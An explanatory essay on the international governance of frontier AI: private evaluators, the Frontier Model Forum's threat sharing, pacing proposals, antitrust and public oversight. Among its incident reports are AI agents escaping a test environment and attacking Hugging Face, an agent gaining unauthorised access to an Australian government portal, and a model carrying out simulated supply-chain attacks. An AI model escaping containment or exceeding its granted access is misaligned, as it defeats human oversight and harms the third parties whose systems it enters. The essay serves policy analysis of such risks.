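# Private evaluators and industry forums in the international governance of advanced AI

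## The organisations involved and what each is meant to do

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, and people in nearly every country use them. Governments usually cannot find out for themselves whether such a model could help someone attack a power grid or grow a dangerous virus, because the company holds the model, the internal test results and the training records, and is often subject to another country's law. Since 2023, private evaluators, industry forums and public testing institutes have taken on parts of this problem.

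A case from 2026 illustrates how few outsiders can examine advanced AI models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to assess the model's safety. Within a week, the institute published a warning about the model's hacking ability. Other governments outside the United States had to rely on what Anthropic and the UK chose to tell them.

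### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. How near is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The industry's own definition, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, is almost the same. It covers general-purpose models that outperform all other models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The two definitions could give different results if a developer keeps its strongest model private, because the Forum compares models only with widely deployed ones. Under either definition, the required capability rises as models improve, so a company that stops improving its models no longer counts as a frontier developer after about a year.

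Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary a good deal. METR, a non-profit evaluator, avoids the term and instead describes future systems with nearly the full range of human abilities, able to run a company at a profit or invent a new technology. Apollo Research, another evaluator, uses the term for its "AGI safety products", which are tools for monitoring the coding agents that companies already use. None of the mandates described below depends on the exact definition.

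An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. In the usual form, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes it, researchers put a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analyse its responses. An audit is an independent check of a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for measuring organisations as well as models, and reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Their audits do both.)

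METR's recent dealings with Anthropic illustrate the difference between testing a model and checking a company's reasoning. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published a summary of its tests of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026. On 5 November it published a review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's August risk report. A risk report is a developer's own published argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. A full audit would go further than both kinds of work and examine, for instance, whether a thief could copy the model, whether staff use a version with fewer safeguards, and who inside the company can stop a release.

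Those extra questions matter because a model can do harm without being released to the public. Brundage and colleagues warn against using a test of one component to judge the risk from the whole organisation. They grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They judge that the best current practice reaches the first level and that the top two are not yet feasible. Many of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, which gives them an interest in the demand for auditing but little reason to rate current practice so low.

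### How the bodies arose

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Its founding text, preserved in the forum's *Our purpose*, describes it as "one vehicle" for discussion and action across companies, alongside the work of governments and international organisations. According to the forum's *Publications* page, Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, and members reached a first agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities in March 2025.

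METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit in Berkeley. The team announced its departure in September 2023 and took its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, that December. Between those dates, it published a description of what it called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer measures what its models can do in dangerous fields, and the more capable they are, the stronger the protections it must have in place before it continues. METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea.

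In November 2023 the British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the United States, China and the European Union among those attending. The UK's institute came out of that summit, and the United States announced its own. Apollo Research, founded the same year, also presented at the summit, according to its *About Apollo*. Private evaluators and public institutes therefore developed at the same time, in a field small enough that they often knew and hired the same people.

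The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the closest thing to a common set of promises by developers. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the leading American developers, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each promised to assess its models for severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

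The commitments are much weaker on outside testing. The signatories agreed to consider the results of evaluations by third parties and governments "as appropriate", which lets each company decide when that is. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The promise to publish had some effect, though. The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their policies, and on 8 February METR released a list of published policies that included those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Writing the kind of policy that ARC Evals had described less than two years earlier was by then close to an industry norm, but that does not mean companies followed their policies.

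Governments also agreed at Seoul to link their institutes, and in November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but CEPA notes that it has since set up its own institute, as have Germany, Brazil and Israel.

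After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The two best-known members had already dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can probably agree more easily on measurement. Agreeing on measurement also commits them to less, since two governments can accept the same test result and draw opposite conclusions about what a company should do.

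### What each body does

A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR. The better-known ones specialise. METR studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a pandemic, and Irregular runs simulated cyberattacks in which the model is sometimes the attacker and sometimes the target. Transluce, which SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* describes as a non-profit laboratory launched in October 2024, builds open tools for examining the inner workings of models.

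AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, aims to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal, according to Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before he co-founded the institute. It is slightly unusual among the organisations here because testing models is not its main business. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank and plans only pilot audits, to show that such audits are feasible. AVERI also helped to found the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that has written a first minimum standard for their work. The association is not an industry forum in the sense used here, because its purpose is to set terms for evaluators, while the Frontier Model Forum is a body of developers.

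The evaluators have different legal forms. METR is a charity under American tax law and, according to its *Privacy Notice*, is incorporated in Delaware. SecureBio, in comments to the US standards agency, called itself a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Irregular is an ordinary company funded by venture capital. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that it is based in Israel and was founded in 2023. Apollo Research spent its first years under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

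Apollo Research (2026) said it moved from a non-profit to a for-profit structure because demand for its work was growing and a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. The company raised money from investors and started a separate product arm. To protect its mission, it reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. These directors are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. There has not yet been a public test of whether one such director on a board of three can hold out against investors.

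The Frontier Model Forum has the legal form of an American trade association, though it says it does not lobby. Its three tasks are to identify good practice and support standards, to advance safety science, and to help companies, governments, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board. A June 2025 version of its *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show, among other things, that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release and that it supports research, including third-party evaluations. The published criteria do not specify how much access an evaluator should get.

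Among the public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute tests models before and after release and publishes some of its methods and findings. It examines how models behave as well as what they know. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, does comparable work with a stronger emphasis on national security and standards. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead supervises developers under a statute, the EU's AI Act.

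| Body | Legal form | Base | Mandate | Source of money | Formal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US charity | Berkeley, California | Measure what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them | Donations and a small EU AI Office contract; free model use, but no cash, from AI companies | None |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | London, with an office in San Francisco | Detect and prevent scheming | Investors and some philanthropy | None |
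| Transluce | Non-profit | United States | Build open tools for understanding AI systems | Donations; about a fifth from earned revenue | None |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Assess and reduce biological risks | Grants, licences to developers, government contracts | None |
| Irregular | Private company | Israel | Test models' cyber abilities and defences | Venture capital and sales | None |
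| AVERI | US charity | United States | Make outside audits effective and universal | Foundations and individual donors, some of them AI company employees | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | US industry non-profit | United States | Good practice, safety science, information sharing | Fees from member companies | None in law; members accept conditions of entry |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | London | Test advanced AI and inform government | Public budget | None |
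| CAISI | Part of the US Department of Commerce | United States | Test advanced AI and support standards | Public budget | None; works through voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Brussels | Supervise general-purpose AI under the AI Act | EU budget | Information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines, through the Commission |
| The Network | Grouping of ten members | No seat; the UK coordinates | Common methods for measuring advanced AI | Members' own budgets | None |

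### Influence without legal power

Only one of the eleven bodies can draw on legal powers over a developer. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, require changes, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules for models on the European market since August 2026. The British and American institutes test only what developers agree to show them. According to CEPA, the UK institute "lacks the power to impose decisions on governments or companies".

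Private bodies have neither a statute nor a state behind them, and what they can achieve depends first on access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now holds the independent seat on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators also cannot stop a release when a result is worrying. Hashim objects in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that developers still make the final decision on what to release and when, even where a government institute has done the testing.

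A reputation for candour gives an evaluator bargaining power. A developer that wants customers and officials to believe its risk report cannot produce that credibility in-house, and it gains little from a reviewer known to approve everything. But the developer can also look for an easier reviewer, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement.

Private organisations have so far gained influence most reliably by working with public authorities, as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test illustrates. The test measures how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. The Frontier Model Forum supported its development through the AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. By early 2026 SecureBio was licensing evaluations to several frontier developers and had a contract with CAISI (Mueller and Donoughe 2026, *SecureBio AI*). The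 EU AI Office then chose a consortium that includes SecureBio to provide biological evaluations in support of the AI Act, and SecureBio (2026) lists the virology test among the tools it will supply. This would give the only authority in the table that can fine a developer a test that industry money helped to create. SecureBio itself has gained no power over anyone, and Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that it is still unclear how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

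The same history makes it hard to treat private, industry and public oversight as three separate systems. METR advises the EU AI Office under contract and receives some of its funding from the UK institute. The dispute is over which of them should lead when a model built in one country puts people in others at risk. One position is that private evaluators should lead because they have scarce expertise, can move faster than a ministry and can work with developers in several countries. A second is that industry forums should lead because developers know their own systems best and can change their practices together without waiting for a treaty. The third is that public authorities must lead because only they can compel a company to give them access, and only they answer to the public for what they do with the findings.

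## The case for coordination through industry forums

Industry forums let developers warn each other about dangers they find in their models. A developer runs a new model internally for weeks or months before most outsiders see it, so its staff are usually the first to notice that the model can do something dangerous or that a safeguard has failed. Their findings often matter to rivals too. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) may work with small changes on another company's model. Telling rivals' security teams in confidence helps them protect their users without giving attackers the jailbreak. Developers can do this before any treaty or statute is in place.

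In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum describes its members as the companies most directly engaged in building technical fixes, and argues that companies stop sharing information once they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that companies should set standards together until laws are passed, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

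The Forum's history only partly supports the claim about speed. Its members took twenty months from its founding to reach their first information-sharing agreement, although they had all joined voluntarily and sharing information was one of the Forum's founding purposes. That is faster than the EU's AI Act, which took a little over three years to go from proposal to law, but slow compared with the pace at which models improve.

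### The Forum and its information-sharing agreement

The six member companies fund the Forum and fill its board. In October 2023, the four founding companies appointed Chris Meserole, from the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, as its first executive director. At the same time, the founders and several philanthropic donors announced more than $10 million for the AI Safety Fund, which began making research grants in April 2024. A body funded and governed by developers knows how they work, but it will probably not publish a standard that one of its members would fail.

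The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces guidance. By the end of July 2026 it listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds, the security of AI agents and measuring the computing power used in training. The five consultation responses on the same list all went to American government bodies, a narrow audience for an organisation that might lead international oversight.

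The agreement of March 2025 goes further than guidance. Under it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members exchange three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, which are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, with details of who may be responsible and how they went about it.
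- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause harm on a large scale. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own.

So far only the members receive this material. The Forum says it brings together the teams in each company that work on a given risk, and that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as training a model to close a known safety gap, improving their monitoring or preparing for an attack. This implies that a company that learns how a rival's model acquired a dangerous skill may not use the knowledge to build a stronger product. It is unclear from the published accounts whether every item goes to all six companies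 and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, the Forum reported that in the agreement's first year members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or hacking that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers and to build channels to governments. In May it still described both as future work.

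The February update does not give the number of items shared or name a model that became safer as a result. The Forum wrote in May that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". That may well be true, but outsiders have only the members' statements as evidence.

### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

The Forum's May brief is mainly an argument for keeping two things apart. Information sharing, as the Forum uses the term, is continuous and voluntary, runs in several directions, and aims to prevent harm. Incident reporting starts with a specific event that meets a defined threshold. The company then notifies a public authority, usually because the law requires it, and the authority gains a view of what is going wrong across the industry. (The brief treats incident response, the work of containing the damage, as a separate task that reporting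 does not perform by itself.)

If telling its peers about a near miss obliges a company to report it, the company's lawyers will advise it to share less. The Forum therefore wants voluntary channels for minor incidents and early warning signs, and narrow, precise definitions of the events that companies must report. It also asks that companies have time to investigate before a report is due, and that those who will have to report help write the definitions. Several of these requests would be convenient for the Forum's members, but the central one is still reasonable because people tend to hide mistakes when admitting them brings punishment.

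Voluntary disclosure can fall short, as an incident in Australia shows. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the government's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and that the prime minister disclosed the incident publicly on 23 September. The Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and announced in November that it would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI was a member of the Forum throughout. The Forum's agreement serves developers' security teams, and foreign governments whose websites are affected are not parties to it.

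The official review of the Australian case also recommended that the government explore protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. This recommendation is similar to the Forum's point, and it suggests that a country can require reporting and still preserve candid exchange, as long as it limits what regulators may do with the reports.

### The Forum's position on outside assessment

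In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Forum says that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". It sees three uses for them. An assessor can check the developer's work by repeating tests or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions, use its own methods to test the model, or supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of viruses.

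The report's reasons are mostly practical. Internal teams know their systems best, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and assessors design their tests so differently that their results are hard to compare. These points were fair in August 2025. But the report also lets the developer decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the work should go, and it recommends giving the assessor only the minimum information necessary. An assessor working on those terms can confirm what the developer chooses to show it, but may never learn what else it could have examined.

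The Forum said it was describing what its members did or were considering. In September 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, went further and each committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Individual members can therefore move ahead of the Forum, whose guidance has to suit all six members.

### Agreeing on pace

Sharing a warning costs a company little. Stopping work because of a rival's warning could cost it its place in the market, and that is what the scheme known as coordinated pausing would ask of it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set it out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in five steps:

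1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work of their own.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

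The third step is the difficult one because a company whose own models have passed every test must stop when another company's model fails. The argument for it is that companies at a similar level will probably run into the same danger soon. If they carry on, the company that tested honestly falls behind and has a reason to test less carefully next time. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The loosest relies on public pressure alone. In the other three, developers agree among themselves to pause, all submit to a single auditor, or are required by law to test and to stop.

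The Forum's agreement already provides part of the third step, since a member can notify the others of a capability of concern. However, the Forum's published accounts of the agreement include no requirement that the others act on the notification.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers called for stronger measures. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

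Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and that hundreds of them took part in the attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

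Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies first admit embedded evaluators, so that outsiders can verify their other promises. Frontier developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step concerns industry forums, and Amodei concedes that parts of it are legally difficult and will need government support.

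The heads of several rival companies replied within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right" and, according to Fladgate, proposed that competitors test one another's models before release. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the plan, arguing that companies already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe speed.

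### What the companies have agreed since

The most ambitious project is a new standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Hassabis proposed a body of this kind in July with the backing of the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the three planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

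Li Jia gives Chinese readers more details from that report in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for how developers report incidents, spell out what developers' existing promises require, and accredit independent auditors. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

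The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. A broker who leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, but a developer could leave SAFA and carry on as before.

Two public declarations followed. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed, among other things, to consult regularly on common standards, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, joined six governments in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports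 that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce its promises.

None of these arrangements, as reported, limits how fast a company may advance, and the clearest slowdown since September has been unilateral. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to improve later ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, for a law binding every frontier developer, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for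 much more capable models. Comparing the two waiting periods gives a rough idea of how much caution a company thinks it can exercise if its competitors don't have to do the same.

### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to release fewer products, or release them later, can look much like a cartel. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. It adds that existing statutory protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

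Amodei responded by asking the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek new regulations and an exemption at the same time. By October the request had apparently grown. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

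Ferguson worries that the leading companies would use safety to shut out challengers, and others share this concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. The danger is just as real if the leading companies have a commercial motive, but that motive is a good reason not to let them set the terms alone.

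Many lawyers and officials think that companies can do a good deal of safety work together without an antitrust waiver. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, argues that the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views and cites a precedent from 2014, when the two American antitrust authorities said that companies sharing technical details of cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law, as long as they did not share prices, output or business plans. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* finds that existing rules allow more joint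 safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

The two sides are partly discussing different conduct. The Forum's exchange of jailbreaks and threats closely resembles what the authorities accepted in 2014. An agreement on when to train or release models affects output and timing, and the 2014 statement does not settle whether that is lawful. Companies could describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would reassure them but would not stop private lawsuits or bind the European Commission and other foreign competition authorities. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection.

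### Companies that defect or never join

Suppose that competition law were no obstacle and five companies agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next. Any of them could gain by secretly starting early. Embedded evaluators might catch the defector, but the other four companies would still need a way to make it stop. A forum can presumably expel a member, but that would release the defector from its promises. The others could stop waiting too, which would end the agreement.

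Amodei has largely accepted this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published eleven weeks after the first essay, he turned to legislation. According to Diario TI, his reason is that a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, so compliance has to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

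Amodei still believes that a company can influence its rivals to some extent by setting an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators supports his view. Setting an example also requires no agreement between competitors, so it raises few problems under competition law. Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic stays in front to set an example, it also pushes its rivals to build faster. He adds that the evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised.

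The Forum is also limited by its membership. Its published list of members in May 2026 did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Meta is a member but opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Li Jia reports that SAFA would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models at first. A pause that left those companies free to continue would give them time to catch up. Sharing threat information is worthwhile even among six companies, since each warning helps whoever receives it, but a pause becomes less valuable with every capable developer that stays outside.

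The Forum has good reason to keep working jailbreaks and accounts of how a model helped with a weapon secret. But it could probably, without helping attackers much, publish how many warnings its members exchanged, how quickly they acted, and how often a warning led to a fix. Until it does, governments in other countries cannot judge whether these exchanges of warnings protect their citizens.

### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

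The Forum's May brief names nuclear energy as an industry to learn from, and nuclear operators have built perhaps the best-known system of peer pressure between companies. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

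INPO sends teams of inspectors, some on loan from other utilities, to every American nuclear plant. They watch the operators at work and grade the plant, and the chief executives learn at a private meeting how each company has done. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account, so a poor one can cost a company money as well as embarrass it. INPO keeps its reports from the public, much as the Forum does with its exchanges, but the federal regulator can see INPO's findings.

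Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator, because a utility that ignored its peers could expect the government to act.

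Operators from many countries set up an international version, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster. It also sends teams to review its members' plants, but it has no regulator of its own to turn to, and national regulators vary in strictness. The Japanese company that ran the Fukushima plant was a member when the plant failed in 2011. Afterwards, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews.

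The Forum has no inspectors or grades, and no insurer uses its judgements. It could gain all three without a new law, and SAFA's planned accreditation of auditors would be a start. The commercial setting would be harder to reproduce. Most American utilities of the 1980s were regional monopolies, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but seldom lost customers to the utility that had criticised it. An AI developer that delays a model on its peers' advice may lose customers to them.

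## The case for public authority over evaluation

The Peach Bottom reactors kept running through years of criticism from other utilities and stopped only when a federal agency ordered it. Advocates of government-led AI evaluation think somebody needs comparable power over frontier developers. A private evaluator or an industry forum can warn a company, but only a state can lawfully stop a release or compel the company to open its records.

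The case for public authority over evaluation rests largely on who bears the risk. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic that a model helped to start never chose the product or agreed to its terms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) treats harm of this kind as a reason for governments to intervene, and compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, in fields such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to check, the risks were uncertain and a failure could badly hurt outsiders. In aviation, officials design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials check the auditors.

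Frontier AI meets all four conditions. Only a few companies build it, and in the nine cases, having few companies also went with more public involvement. But the comparison mainly describes how governments divide the work. Stein and colleagues did not measure which divisions prevented accidents. They assumed that an auditor suited to the conditions would be effective.

The other main argument is accountability. Legislators can question the head of a public agency and cut its budget, and voters can remove the government that appointed them. Nobody outside METR or Anthropic has comparable power over either organization. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal policy institute, says decisions about AI safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye", according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. He argues that independent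 checks weaken when laboratories police their own models and the government's role stays unclear.

### Three forms of public leadership

Public authority is most direct when public institutes do the testing themselves. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the US Department of Energy test advanced models. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Stein and colleagues would let only public bodies run the most safety-critical tests, especially those in which the tester sees some or all of a model's inner workings. Private firms could test models from the outside and audit companies' governance and security under official supervision. They roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for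 this.

Under a second form, public bodies license and supervise private evaluators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private regulators compete to deliver them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would accept either this arrangement or testing by a government agency. Under his proposal, a qualified third party must test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, but only on those grounds and with protections against political favouritism. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

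The FAA's history also shows a risk of licensing. The agency had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency that relies on others for testing still needs enough experts of its own to catch what the testers miss.

The third form is an international inspectorate. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, wrote in May 2023 that the most advanced projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea the following month but pointed out that only member states could create such an agency. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter version that year. Their international body would certify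 countries' regulators instead of inspecting companies, and its members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries.

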